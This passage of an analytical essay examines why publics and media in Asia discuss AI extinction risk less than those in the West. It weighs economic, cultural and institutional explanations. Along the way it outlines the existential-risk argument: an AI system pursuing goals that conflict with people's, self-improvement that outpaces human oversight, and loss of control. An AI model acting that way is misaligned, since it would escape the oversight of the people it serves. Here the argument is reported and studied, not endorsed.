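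Sun's reporting from the United States complicates the argument, because Americans have benefited from AI too. They admit that chatbots speed up their emails and that robotaxis may be a little safer than human drivers. But they don't think faster emails are worth something that "might take my job and kill us all", and when companies promise to cure every disease, they ask Sun where the cancer cure is. If Sun is right, these Americans are comparing small benefits with an enormous danger that AI companies have told them about. A Chinese patient who skips a four-hour queue gets a bigger benefit, and may also have heard much less about the danger. It is hard to tell which difference matters more.

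### Countries with a position to protect

Ipsos has proposed that the real divide is between countries protecting their position in the world and countries hoping to change it. In this account, upheaval threatens countries that are comfortable now and gives the others a chance to move up. That would explain why Americans, who are near the top, are gloomy about AI, while Indians, who expect to rise, are hopeful.

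Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*, which covers 30 countries in 2025, provides some support for this explanation. It reports that excitement about AI "seems tied to economic outlooks". People who expect their economy to improve may expect AI to help. But a habit of giving cheerful answers or acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree with survey statements, would produce the same pattern.

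Nigeria and Brazil, which are outside Asia, were among the most positive countries about AI in Public First's poll. This suggests that the positive attitudes are linked to lower incomes rather than anything specifically Asian. Bárbara Mota's newspaper study also supports this explanation, since newspapers in the Global South wrote about AI as a way to catch up.

Neither Nigeria nor Brazil has had anything like China's growth over the past 40 years, so few people there can be optimistic for the reason Wang gives. Optimists there are more likely to be hoping for a change than expecting an old trend to continue.

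Singapore doesn't fit so neatly. It is one of the richest countries in the world and has a lot to lose, yet its people are nearly twice as likely as Americans to be excited about AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that more than 80 percent of Singaporeans expect AI to change their lives profoundly within three to five years. But they are almost as nervous as Americans. Perhaps people feel both excited and nervous when they have a lot to lose but have done well out of every earlier wave of technology. South Koreans, who are rich, excited and very worried about their jobs, may be in the same position.

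Ipsos' proposal becomes too easy to satisfy if it relies on recent growth in Singapore and South Korea but on low income in Nigeria and Brazil, because the cause can then change whenever a country doesn't fit. It also doesn't explain a large difference within the West. Danes are rich and have plenty to protect, but YouGov found them much more hopeful about AI than people in the English-speaking countries.

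The proposal has a more basic weakness when applied to existential risk. A country's rank affects what it stands to gain or lose from new industries and lost jobs, but extinction would kill Nigerians and Americans alike, and being poor is no reason to think it less likely. At most, people who hope to rise might accept more danger for the chance to do so.

### Japan's unconvinced public

Japan is the strongest counterexample to the idea that governments can persuade their citizens to like AI. Its ministers promote the technology about as eagerly as China's do. By July 2026 they had made a government AI system available to 180,000 public employees, partly to lead by example. Yet in Ipsos' survey that year, Japanese people were far less excited about AI than Chinese people were. The government wrote in its first basic plan for AI of the need to "dispel public anxiety". Japan's AI law dates only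 from 2025, so opinion could still change, but so far promotion hasn't achieved much without a receptive public.

The Sasakawa Peace Foundation article proposes three causes of Japanese pessimism.

Economic pessimism is one factor in how people view AI, because people who expect hard times tend to notice what they could lose from a new technology. Japanese people are more pessimistic about the economy than other Asians. Younger workers and those on non-standard contracts are the most afraid of losing work to AI.

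The article also cites low trust in authority as a cause. Japanese people have little confidence in government, business or the media, and the government and large companies are the ones pushing AI. Similarly, much of the public objected to the My Number national identity card, which officials promoted hard.

Lastly, few Japanese people use AI. In an OECD comparison, about 19 percent of Japanese employees used it at work, against 30 to 55 percent in the other countries. Among non-users, around 40 percent said it was unnecessary in their lives, and slightly more said they didn't know how to use it. The article allows that low use could be both a result and a cause of the belief that AI is unnecessary. A shopkeeper who assumes a chatbot is useless won't try one, and so won't find out whether it could do the accounts.

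All three explanations are reasonable, but low use best fits Japan's low nervousness about AI. In Ipsos' survey, Japanese people were less nervous about AI than Chinese people, and only about half as likely to be nervous as Americans. Economic gloom and distrust should make people more nervous, whereas people rarely feel nervous about something they ignore. Much of what the surveys have found may be better described as indifference than pessimism.

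The way Japanese people answer surveys may exaggerate the pessimism too. The Sasakawa article relies on the share of people in each country who agreed with statements about AI, and Japanese respondents seem reluctant to agree with statements of many kinds. For instance, they were among the least likely to predict an asteroid strike. But some of the pessimism is real. In the British government's survey, more people in Japan thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits than thought the opposite.

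If the Japanese talk little about existential risk, it can't be because enthusiasm for AI has overcome their doubts. They may just talk less about AI. Newspapers in Tokyo and Beijing could then give the risk little coverage for nearly opposite reasons, indifference in Tokyo and official enthusiasm in Beijing, and a single theory of "Asian" attitudes would get at least one of them wrong.

### Whether hopes crowd out fears

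The evidence so far is mostly about optimism, but people can be hopeful about AI and still take the risk of extinction seriously, as the surveys of South Koreans and of elite Chinese students showed.

Defenders of the development explanation can answer that attention is limited. Newspapers have limited space, and a family with a sick child and an unreliable water supply has little time to worry about other things. People in poorer countries might agree that AI could end humanity if a pollster asked, but they would seldom bring it up themselves. This reply is sensible because it doesn't assume that people who rarely mention the risk feel safe from it.

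India's guidelines offer a small example of how this could happen. The committee included loss of control in a full page on risks but dropped it from a one-paragraph account, which kept deepfakes, discrimination and national security. Editors with little space may make the same choice for the same reason, which is that readers already know someone who has fallen for a fake video.

GlobeScan's survey seems to count against the idea. If urgent needs pushed AI's dangers out of mind, young people in India and Indonesia should worry less about them than young Europeans do. In fact young Indians and Indonesians were more than twice as likely as young Dutch people and Italians to call those dangers very serious. There are two problems with using the survey this way:

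- GlobeScan let people rate every problem separately. A young woman in Bihar could call both unsafe water and AI "very serious", but she might leave AI out if she could name only three problems.
- The survey was online, so it missed many of the poorest people, who have the most urgent needs.

Changes over time suggest that hope and worry about AI can grow together. Across the countries in Stanford HAI's report, the share of people who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI rose from 55 percent in 2024 to 59 percent in 2025, while the share who felt nervous rose to 52 percent. Nervousness increased most sharply in India, where the public is also among the most hopeful.

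Governments have also paid attention to both growth and risk. Japan began revising its first plan after only six months, partly because of more capable models. Jiji Press' *Japan to Enhance Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (2026) reports that officials had systems such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind when they stressed the growing risk of cyberattacks. In the second plan, the Government of Japan calls AI's risks "increasingly complex and serious" and promises to evaluate the most capable models for threats to national security, without cutting back its promises about growth.

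Development framing shows more clearly in how the Japanese officials interpreted one fact. They noted that AI can now write software, which makes "AI creating AI" possible. This is a main premise of the usual argument for existential risk, in which it marks the stage where AI systems start to improve faster than people can follow. The officials used it to argue that Japan should move faster. They mentioned it in a passage about progress in AI agents, whose adoption they called a matter of national strength, and didn't return to it when they listed the dangers.

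Chinese leaders similarly promote AI while warning about it. Xi has told the AI industry to "prioritise practical application" and warned a meeting of Communist Party leaders that AI must not "spiral out of control". The AI+ targets were already in force when he gave that warning, and he didn't suspend them.

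## Whether religion, philosophy and fiction explain the gap

Many writers attribute Asian calm about AI to religion, philosophy and fiction. They point out that Confucian, Daoist and Buddhist thinkers didn't place humans above the rest of nature, and that Japanese children grew up with friendly robots in their comics while Americans grew up with *The Terminator*. Experiments show that Americans, Chinese people and Japanese people want somewhat different things from lifelike machines, but these experiments are about robots and companionship, and none of the main ones covered extinction. Shared heritage also can't explain why people in China and Japan, which have much of it in common, feel so differently about AI.

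People often reduce the cultural explanation to a slogan. In the Goethe-Institut's *Culture shock in the robot age*, Emily Cross, who studies how people respond to robots, quotes the writer Thomas Ramge's claim that Europeans treat robots as enemies, Americans as servants, the Chinese as colleagues and the Japanese as friends, but she doubts that research fully supports such strict divisions. There are more careful versions of the explanation for China, Japan and the Christian West.

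### Humans as one part of nature

Bing Song, director of the Berggruen Institute China Center, makes the philosophical case in an essay for the magazine Noema. Song gives three reasons why there has been "much less panic in China than in the West" about existential risk.

One explanation is that the main schools of Chinese thought don't put people at the top of the universe. In the *I Ching*, an ancient classic that influenced both Confucians and Daoists, heaven, earth and man belong together, and people flourish by following nature's laws. Buddhists teach that all sentient beings are equal. Daoist stories are full of immortals, so to a Daoist a thinking machine might be just another "super-being".

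Song also argues that Chinese people are more used to the idea of constant change, which is central to the *I Ching* and to Buddhist teaching on impermanence. Lastly, all three schools stress self-improvement. Many Chinese philosophers therefore see people as the source of the danger, and think humans can't build moral machines until they become more responsible themselves.

People who don't believe in human supremacy might find it less humbling to be surpassed by a machine, but the machine would be no less dangerous. In the usual argument for existential risk, people die or lose power because a very capable system pursues a goal that conflicts with theirs. That could happen whether or not they believed humans were superior. Blaming human failings could even make someone more afraid, since flawed people run the companies racing to build advanced AI.

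Song also mentions that many Chinese philosophers doubt machines will ever surpass human intelligence, a belief that bears more directly on extinction. Anyone who shares this doubt rejects the first step of the argument for existential risk. But the doubt fits poorly with the rest of the case, because it treats human intelligence as special. Not every defender of the cultural account shares it. In Asia Times' *China's cultural advantage in the AI age* (2025), Jan Krikke assumes that AI will surpass people and argues that China's Confucian and Daoist background leaves it unusually well prepared to steer superintelligence. A Chinese reader could therefore be calm either because they doubt superintelligence will arrive or because they expect China to handle it well.

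The same traditions also give people reasons to limit AI. According to Song, Confucian scholars seem the most alarmed about some uses of robots, such as caring for elderly parents, because family duties are the foundation of Confucian ethics. Song adds that AI is not a natural development, so respect for nature should sometimes lead people to suppress it.

### Spirits in stones and robots in comics

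The Japanese version starts from Shinto, Japan's original religion, in which spirits can inhabit objects. MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho (2008), in *Does Japan really have robot mania*, ask why a robot shouldn't have a spirit if a stone or a tree can. They contrast this with the Book of Genesis, in which God creates man in his own image, so a devout Jew or Christian might see a humanlike machine as an attempt to take God's place. Makoto Nishimura, a pioneer of Japanese robotics, did not share this worry in 1928, reasoning that if humans were the children of nature, the artificial humans they made were "nature's grandchildren".

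Fiction provides a similar contrast. In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*, a scientist's creature turns on him. In Karel Čapek's 1921 play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot", manufactured workers rebel and kill almost everyone. In *The Terminator*, a military computer network starts a nuclear war. Japan's most famous robot is probably Astro Boy, whom Osamu Tezuka began drawing in 1951. An inventor builds him to replace a son and then rejects him, but he becomes a hero who fights crime. Doraemon is a robot cat from the future who helps a hapless schoolboy. Bartneck, Suzuki and colleagues (2007) note in *The influence of people's culture and prior experiences with Aibo* that Japanese stories have good and bad robots alongside good and bad people, so the fight is seldom between humans and machines.

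Fiction has a clearer link to extinction than Shinto does, because *R.U.R.* and *The Terminator* are about machines wiping people out. These stories give reporters an image that readers recognise, and they could make existential risk more salient even to people who find the plots silly.

### Christian ideas about the end of the world

Another version traces Western warnings to Christianity. Christians have traditionally expected history to end in catastrophe and judgement, followed by salvation for some. People raised on that story might readily believe that a new technology will bring either disaster or paradise. The religion scholar Robert Geraci made a related argument in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) about researchers who hoped to escape death by moving their minds into machines. Geraci mostly described hopes, but warnings that everyone will die are just as absolute.

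Other religions besides Christianity also have stories about the end times. Muslims expect a day of judgement, Hindu texts describe a dark age that ends in destruction and renewal, and many East Asian Buddhists believed they were living in a final age of decline.

The idea also fits poorly with differences within Asia. If Christian beliefs made people readier to expect a catastrophe from AI, the Philippines should stand out, since most Filipinos are Catholic. But in the Ipsos survey of late 2024, once answers about asteroids are subtracted, Filipinos were less inclined to expect a rogue AI than the Japanese, of whom only about one in a hundred is Christian. South Korea fits better, since it has a large Christian minority and its people were more inclined to expect a rogue AI than Filipinos or the Japanese. However, people in secular France were also more inclined to expect one than people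 in the more devout United States. These figures give the idea little support, though they don't rule it out, since people can absorb a story without going to church.

### From an old belief to a missing headline

Any of these accounts can explain the gap only if the tradition contains the idea and people today hold it or have picked up habits from it. The idea must also make them less afraid of machines, and being less afraid must make them less likely to believe that AI could cause human extinction or to talk about it.

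Even if believing that objects can have spirits makes people less afraid of robots, and being less afraid of robots makes them think extinction less likely, the overall effect on views about extinction could be tiny. Suppose 60 percent of people in one country and 30 percent in another hold the belief. Suppose it makes a third of them less afraid of robots, and a fifth of these less fearful people also think extinction less likely as a result. The 30-point difference in belief would lead to a 10-point difference in fear of robots and a 2-point difference in views on extinction, which most surveys would miss.

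### Whether people still hold these views

Lee and Šabanović directly tested religion and fiction as explanations in *Culturally Variable Preferences for Robot Design and Use* (2014). They surveyed 73 people in South Korea, 99 in the United States and 46 in Turkey about their beliefs and the robots they would accept. The table shows average answers on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is the strongest agreement or willingness.

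| Statement or question | South Korea | United States | Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans are unique among creatures | 3.46 | 3.38 | 3.33 |
| Humans own nature and can use it as a tool | 2.31 | 1.93 | 1.51 |
| A tree has a soul | 2.93 | 2.14 | 4.35 |
| A robot could have a soul | 2.09 | 1.88 | 2.03 |
| Would want a robot's help at home | 4.01 | 2.78 | 3.76 |

South Koreans were much keener than Americans to have a robot at home, as the cultural account predicts, but not for the reasons it gives. They were just as likely as Americans to think humans are unique and, if anything, more likely to think humans own nature. Turks, most of whom were Muslim or not religious, were the most likely to say that trees have souls. Few people thought that robots could have souls.

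Religious affiliation did not correlate with the kinds of robot people preferred, and believing that trees have souls did not correlate with wanting a humanlike robot. But people who thought a robot should know whom to bow to were more willing to have one at home (a correlation of 0.42, where 1 is a perfect correlation). This may be a Confucian influence, but people who already imagine robots as members of the household would want them to have manners anyway.

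Familiarity with friendly robots didn't explain much either. Ninety-one percent of the South Koreans knew Astro Boy, compared with 66 percent of the Americans and 11 percent of the Turks, yet the Turks were nearly as willing as the South Koreans to have a robot at home. Across the whole sample, knowing Astro Boy correlated only weakly with accepting robots at home (0.29). The sample was small, and 70 of the 99 Americans lived in one university town, so the result is suggestive at best.

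Japanese people may be more open than Americans to the idea of a machine with a soul. In *Cross-Cultural Differences in Comfort with Humanlike Robots*, Castelo and Sarvary (2022) asked about 200 people in each country whether robots have souls, on a scale from 0 to 10. Japanese participants averaged 2.9, which is low but well above the American average of 0.7. MacDorman and colleagues describe interviews in which Japanese robotics researchers often gave Shinto animism as a reason for their country's acceptance of robots, but none admitted to believing in it.

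Song concedes that the human-centred thinking that China's traditional schools of thought rejected is still common there. There is little evidence from India. *Imagining Others' Minds*, an article on children's role play, cites research in which adults in China and India were more inclined than American adults to attribute human qualities to non-human things.

Defenders of this account can say that old ideas survive as habits, much as people who never pray still bury their dead in churchyards. That is plausible, but it makes the account hard to test, because what people say they believe would no longer count against it.

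### How Japanese and American people feel about robots

Japanese people in the 2000s generally didn't like robots more than Americans did, which counts against the idea that Shinto and Astro Boy made them less afraid of machines. Bartneck and colleagues gave 467 people in seven countries a questionnaire on negative attitudes to robots, scored from 1 (least negative) to 5. On interacting with robots, Americans averaged 1.49, Japanese participants 1.75 and Chinese participants 2.17, though the difference between Americans and Japanese participants could be due to chance. Americans were also the least negative about robots' influence on society. On robots and emotions, Japanese participants were the most negative of the seven groups. About half the participants came from online communities for Aibo, Sony's robot dog, so their views may not match those of the general public.

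MacDorman and colleagues compared 731 staff at Indiana University and Osaka University. The Japanese staff had much more experience of robots and said they felt slightly warmer towards them, but both groups preferred people to robots. On a scale from −3 (strongly prefer people) to +3 (strongly prefer robots), Japanese men averaged −1.76 and American men −2.23.

The researchers also tested for feelings that participants might not admit to, by having them sort pictures as fast as they could with two keys. Someone who associates robots with danger will be quicker when robots and weapons share a key than when humans and weapons do. Both groups associated weapons more with robots than with humans, and the association was somewhat stronger among Americans (0.23 against 0.15 among men, where 0 means no difference). There was no difference between the countries in a similar test with pleasant words.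 MacDorman and colleagues concluded that the similarities were more striking than the differences, and that Japan did not have a "robot mania".

A clearer difference appears when robots look human. Castelo and Sarvary showed people a photograph and asked how comfortable they would feel with the person or robot in it. In one experiment with 393 participants, some were told that a photograph of a real woman showed a human, while others were told that the same photograph showed a robot. The table shows average comfort in that experiment on a scale from 0 to 10.

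| What participants saw | Americans | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| A woman, described as human | 8.4 | 7.4 |
| Kuri, a robot that looks little like a human | 6.8 | 7.0 |
| The same woman, described as a robot | 4.6 | 5.7 |
| Nadine, a robot made to look like her | 3.3 | 5.2 |

Americans were far less comfortable with the humanlike robot Nadine than with the machine-like Kuri, while the drop among Japanese participants was about half as large. In another of Castelo and Sarvary's experiments, the ability to understand and express emotions made a robot less appealing to Americans and slightly more appealing to Japanese people. These results fit the idea that Americans dislike machines that blur the line between humans and things. But the difference between countries in how people reacted to human likeness explained only about 2 to 4 percent of the variation in their answers, and Americans were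 sometimes more comfortable than Japanese participants with robots that looked like machines.

It is hard to link unease about humanlike robots to fear of extinction. Most extinction warnings are about programs running in data centres, which have no skin, hair or face to unsettle anyone. Someone who finds the robot Nadine creepy may have no opinion about whether such a program could escape human control.

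### Autonomy, control and chatbots in China

*How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a study about China, comes closest to the subject of losing control. The researchers asked 348 people to imagine an ideal AI for one of six jobs, such as running a home, teaching or protecting wildlife. They started from a theory in cultural psychology that European Americans tend to see themselves as independent individuals who act on their surroundings, while Chinese people tend to see themselves as connected to their surroundings and shaped by them. If the theory is right, Chinese people should mind less if those surroundings include an active machine.

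Participants chose between nine pairs of descriptions, such as an AI with "little autonomy" and one with autonomy. The percentages below are derived from the researchers' published averages.

| Preferred an AI that… | European Americans | African Americans | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has autonomy | 28% | 48% | 76% |
| Has feelings and emotions | 24% | 44% | 82% |
| Has spontaneity | 25% | 31% | 63% |
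| Deals with people on its own terms | 20% | 20% | 52% |

These differences are large, and acquiescence bias can't easily explain them because participants had to choose between two descriptions. Across all nine pairs, group membership explained about a third of the variation in scores. If half of Chinese people really want an AI that sets the terms, a warning about losing control of AI may well sound less frightening to them.

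The groups were much closer, however, when the researchers asked directly how important it was for people to control what the AI did. All three wanted control. Chinese participants averaged 3.72 out of 5, African Americans 4.08 and European Americans 4.21, and group membership explained only about 5 percent of the variation. Lee and Šabanović likewise found that only 15 percent of South Koreans, 13 percent of Americans and 11 percent of Turks wanted fully autonomous robots. People can want an AI tutor that takes initiative and still want to be able to switch it off.

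The African American results don't fit a religious explanation well. African Americans are, on average, more devoutly Christian than white Americans, yet they were more likely than European Americans to prefer an AI with autonomy and emotions, though less likely than Chinese participants. Ge and colleagues' explanation, based on how people see themselves in relation to others, fits these results better than one based on Genesis. The Chinese sample was also younger and more male than the American ones. The differences remained when the researchers adjusted for age, sex, income and familiarity with AI, but the 116 Chinese participants were recruited online and can't represent China as a whole.

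Psychologists in Canada reported the largest recent test in 2025, in which 984 adults in China, Japan and the United States read a text conversation after which one person felt emotionally connected to the other party. Half were told the other party was human, and half that it was a chatbot. Americans approved of the connection clearly less when it was with a chatbot, while Chinese participants approved of both about equally. Here too, grouping China and Japan as "East Asia" would hide a difference, because Japanese participants reacted to the chatbot much as Americans did. They also found the conversations more unnerving overall, whether the other party was described as a human or a chatbot.

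Both the Chinese and the Japanese participants expected to enjoy talking to a chatbot more than Americans did, and the psychologists found that this was partly because they more readily attributed human qualities to technology. That tendency could also make a dangerous AI easier to imagine. The argument for existential risk depends on a system that pursues its own goals, and people who think a chatbot has a mind will find this easier to believe than people who think of it as a calculator. The reader in South Korea who feared that machines would keep people as servants saw AI as humanlike.

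### The gardener, the cyborg and the Tamil robot

Critics of the cultural account argue that it leaves out the parts of each tradition that contradict it. One of the best-known passages about machines in Chinese philosophy is hostile to them. In the *Zhuangzi*, a Daoist classic, a gardener carries water from a well in a jar. A student of Confucius tells him about a device that could water a hundred plots in a day. The gardener already knows of it but says he would be ashamed to use it, because he believes people who rely on machines develop machine-like hearts.

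Big Think objects that Song's argument relies on schools of thought whose early followers "often rebuked machines". Daoism also informs modern criticism of AI, such as D'Ambrosio's *A Daoist-Inspired Critique of AI's Promises* (2025).

People have even used the same philosophies to explain the opposite attitude. The Berggruen Institute's *AI Narratives* describes a common belief that Daoists and Confucians held back Chinese technology by teaching that man-made things disturb the natural order. A Professor Zhang disputes this, pointing out that people kept inventing things through the Han, Tang, Song and Yuan dynasties, whatever philosophers thought. If philosophers' disapproval didn't stop people from using new machines then, it's hard to see why their tolerance would make people relaxed about AI now.

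Asian fiction also includes dangerous machines. In the Japanese film *Ghost in the Shell* (1995), a program built for spying becomes conscious and takes over people's minds. In the Tamil film *Enthiran* (2010), an Indian scientist's robot falls in love with his girlfriend, turns violent and builds an army of copies of itself. In the Chinese blockbuster *The Wandering Earth II* (2023), a supercomputer causes disasters that threaten all of humanity. China's most famous modern science-fiction novel, *The Three-Body Problem*, is about an alien civilisation that intends to wipe humans out, so the idea of human extinction is familiar to Chinese readers.

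Western audiences also love friendly robots such as R2-D2, and Astro Boy is less cheerful than his reputation suggests. MacDorman and colleagues see ambivalence in Japanese robot stories, which often show people trying to dominate machines that can feel. Examples like these can't settle whether Western and Asian fiction portray machines differently, because people on either side can always find more. A researcher would have to count how often machines threaten humanity in the films and comics that people in each country watch and read. Even that comparison would be complicated by Hollywood's reach, since audiences in Seoul and Mumbai have also seen films such as *The Terminator*.

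### Robots as national policy

Some scholars think public relations partly explains Japan's fondness for robots. Lee and Šabanović cite critics who argue that positive views of robots in Japan came from years of effort by government, industry and universities, not from an existing cultural leaning. The anthropologist Jennifer Robertson has argued that Japanese officials promoted household robots to cope with an ageing population without admitting many foreign workers, and to preserve a traditional idea of the family. Appeals to Shinto and Astro Boy made the policy look natural.

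The cultural references can be real even if Robertson is right, because a government can only use stories that people already know. But if official campaigns explain much of the gap, the cultural account becomes another form of the development explanation and has the same problem, which is that decades of promotion have not made the Japanese public enthusiastic about AI.

A related objection is that these explanations rely on stereotypes. MacDorman and colleagues suggest that the image of robot-mad Japan may reflect Western journalists more than the Japanese. "Asian philosophy" is an even looser idea. Confucianism and Shinto can't explain attitudes in mostly Hindu India or mostly Muslim Indonesia, and an account limited to East Asia still has to explain why Chinese people are far more excited about AI than Japanese people are. Buddhism can't explain that difference, because the two countries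 share it.

### Old stories and sudden changes

Americans became much more pessimistic about AI in about two years. Genesis, *Frankenstein* and *The Terminator* can't by themselves explain such a sudden change, because culture usually changes slowly and Americans already knew these stories. They also knew them in the mid-2000s, when American respondents to a survey by Bartneck and colleagues were the least negative of seven nationalities about interacting with robots.

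Defenders of the cultural explanation reasonably reply that culture can affect how people respond to an event without causing it. When ChatGPT and its successors made powerful AI seem real, Americans had a century of stories about murderous machines to draw on, and reporters could refer to *The Terminator* without explaining it. On this view, warnings could spread faster in one country than in another even if neither country's culture had changed.

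Cultural attitudes can also change faster than critics assume. The Canadian psychologists found that, among students of East Asian descent, those born in Canada expected to enjoy talking to a chatbot about a quarter of a standard deviation less than those born elsewhere. If upbringing was the reason, one generation was enough to change the attitude. That is some evidence that culture matters, but it makes ancient philosophy a less likely source of the attitude than the schools, media and technology children grow up with.

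Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal's collection *Imagining AI* (2023) offers a way to include culture in the explanation without relying on stereotypes. *Imagining AI* examines how people in many countries have pictured intelligent machines, and it covers politics, history and film as well as religion. It treats culture as varied and open to argument, so a frightening Japanese robot or a friendly American one doesn't refute a cultural explanation of this kind. This approach describes more fairly how people relate to stories, but it explains less of the regional gap, because the more the traditions within each country disagree, the harder it is to derive one Asian attitude and one Western attitude from them.

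The claim that familiar stories help the fear of extinction spread can at least be tested. Researchers could give people in Osaka, Chengdu and Ohio the same report of the break-in at Hugging Face, with a reference to *The Terminator* in half the copies, and ask what worried them about it. If the claim is right, a larger share of people in Ohio should mention extinction even when their copy leaves out the film, and people who know more films about killer machines should mention it more often in all three places. If the answers were much the same everywhere, the gap would more likely come from differences in which reports people get to read.

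## Who issues warnings, and who is free to

Most public warnings that AI could end humanity come from a small network of researchers, company leaders and non-profit organisations, centred on the San Francisco Bay Area and Oxford. Asia has far fewer such people, and they speak mainly to officials and to one another. Asian readers could therefore hear less about existential risk even if they are just as inclined to believe in it.

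Political control is a rival explanation for China, where the authorities decide who may organise and campaign. This control helps explain why China has no popular movement against dangerous AI. But Chinese readers can find a good deal about human extinction if they look for it, and Chinese censorship can't explain a shortage of warnings in Japan or India.

### How the worry became a profession

People have imagined murderous machines for a century, but a few organisations began paying people to work on the danger. In 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American researcher, co-founded a group that later moved to the Bay Area and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He also started LessWrong, a website where many programmers and students first read the argument that AI could threaten human survival. Nick Bostrom, whose definition of existential risk is the standard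 one, founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to a wider public.

Effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money, came to rank AI among the most important causes. Their largest funder, Open Philanthropy, paid for research positions, student groups and policy institutes, and in 2017 it pledged $30 million to OpenAI. As a result, a student in Berkeley who feared superintelligence could find colleagues, a salary and readers, most of which a student in Osaka with the same fear would have had to look for abroad.

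The worry also spread among people who later ran AI companies. *The AI Existential Risk Essays, US vs China* (Parekh, 2026) traces the industry's split to an all-night argument in Napa in 2015. Elon Musk said that machines would destroy humanity, and Google's co-founder Larry Page accused him of favouring his own species. Musk helped to found OpenAI that year, and several of its staff left to start Anthropic in 2021. Many of today's warnings therefore come from people who build the technology, and reporters find those warnings more newsworthy than a philosopher's book.

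The warnings reached a mass audience in September 2026. On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Mok's *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (2026) reports that the post had 172 million views, though X counts each appearance on a screen, not each person. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon and put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10 percent. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the leading laboratories to slow down. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real* (2026) reports that Musk replied "Dario is right".

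People who reject the warnings also helped to publicise them, because editors can cover a dispute between famous people even if they think extinction is far-fetched. Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026) was a guide to the people on each side, with Amodei on one and, on the other, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who calls the idea nonsense.

Newspapers in Asia can print all of this as foreign news, but they mostly lack similar local stories, such as a resignation in Shenzhen or a quarrel between executives in Seoul.

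### Scientists who warn in China

Some Chinese scientists warn about the dangers of AI as bluntly as anyone in California. Andrew Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. In 2024 he told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that people had found a way to create a far more powerful species, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes him as one of the main conveners of international meetings on the subject.

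Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI carried a risk of human extinction in both the short and long term. The next year he said in an interview that a superintelligence would see people "as humans see ants". MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects these remarks and many others. MIRI wants governments to cooperate on stopping superintelligence, so it has a reason to look for encouraging examples, but the scientists made these statements in public.

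Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, a professor at Tsinghua University, also helped found the International Dialogues on AI Safety with the Western computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Participants meet for a few days, agree on a statement about the dangers of AI and sign it. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), they have met five times since October 2023, in Oxford, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. In London they concentrated on cyberattacks and biological weapons, and mentioned loss of control among the broader challenges ahead.

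Singer and colleagues found that a small group of Chinese experts had worried about catastrophic risk since the late 2010s, so these scientists didn't simply copy a Western idea. But contact with foreigners gave the subject standing in China. Chinese academics signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction in May 2023, and that November Britain invited China to its AI safety summit. In June 2024 the American physicist Max Tegmark raised the idea of a Chinese safety institute at a conference in Beijing, and several Chinese panellists liked it. The China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of existing institutions, debuted eight months later at a summit in Paris.

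That history supports the supply explanation, because Chinese discussion grew as particular people met and worked together. It also shows that they were speaking largely to foreign audiences and the Chinese government, since the association's main job is to represent China abroad and advise the government. As of June 2025 it did not test Chinese models itself, whereas the British and American institutes tested models from their own countries. It published so little about itself that Singer and colleagues had to rely on dozens of interviews. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who seems closely connected to the association, announced its launch in an English-language newspaper.

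Concordia AI, an AI safety group with offices in Beijing and Singapore, has a similar position. Its founder, Brian Tse, advises the World AI Conference and sits on the safety committee of China's AI Industry Alliance, according to GovAI's *Brian Tse*. Concordia's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, records that in 2026 alone the group published an annual report, ran a forum in Shanghai, and relaunched a service that monitors dangerous abilities in advanced models. Its staff also warned in May that safeguards against loss of control had stagnated. But Concordia writes the newsletter in English, for foreigners who want to know about China. An American group with the same findings would probably send them to newspapers and senators.

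Chinese technical research on the subject is also substantial, but few newspaper readers would come across it. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on the safety of the most advanced systems, and 11 main research groups.

The scientists who warn about AI don't speak for their whole profession. In December 2026 Gao Wen, who directs a large state laboratory in Shenzhen and advises the government on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount". He said China should not impose restrictions "simply because of one concern or another" (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). Officials have also ranked the danger fairly low. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that people could lose control of very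 capable AI, but gave this risk medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely to happen soon.

### Safety institutes elsewhere in Asia

Governments in the rest of Asia have set up institutes of their own, most of them before China did.

| Country | Launch of its AI safety institute | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | February 2024 | Part of a government technology agency |
| Singapore | May 2024 | Based at a university research centre |
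| South Korea | November 2024 | Part of a state research institute |
| India | January 2025 | Network of existing institutions |
| China | February 2025 | Network of existing institutions |

Not all AI safety institutes warn about extinction. Some work mainly on privacy, bias or harmful images. South Korea's listed loss of control among the dangers it would address, but India didn't discuss whether advanced AI might be hard to control when it announced its institute, Singer and colleagues note. Government researchers also have little reason to alarm the public. They write guides for testing chatbots, which give reporters little material for headlines.

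Independent groups are small and recent. Researchers in Japan founded the non-profit AI Alignment Network in 2023, more than twenty years after Yudkowsky co-founded his non-profit.

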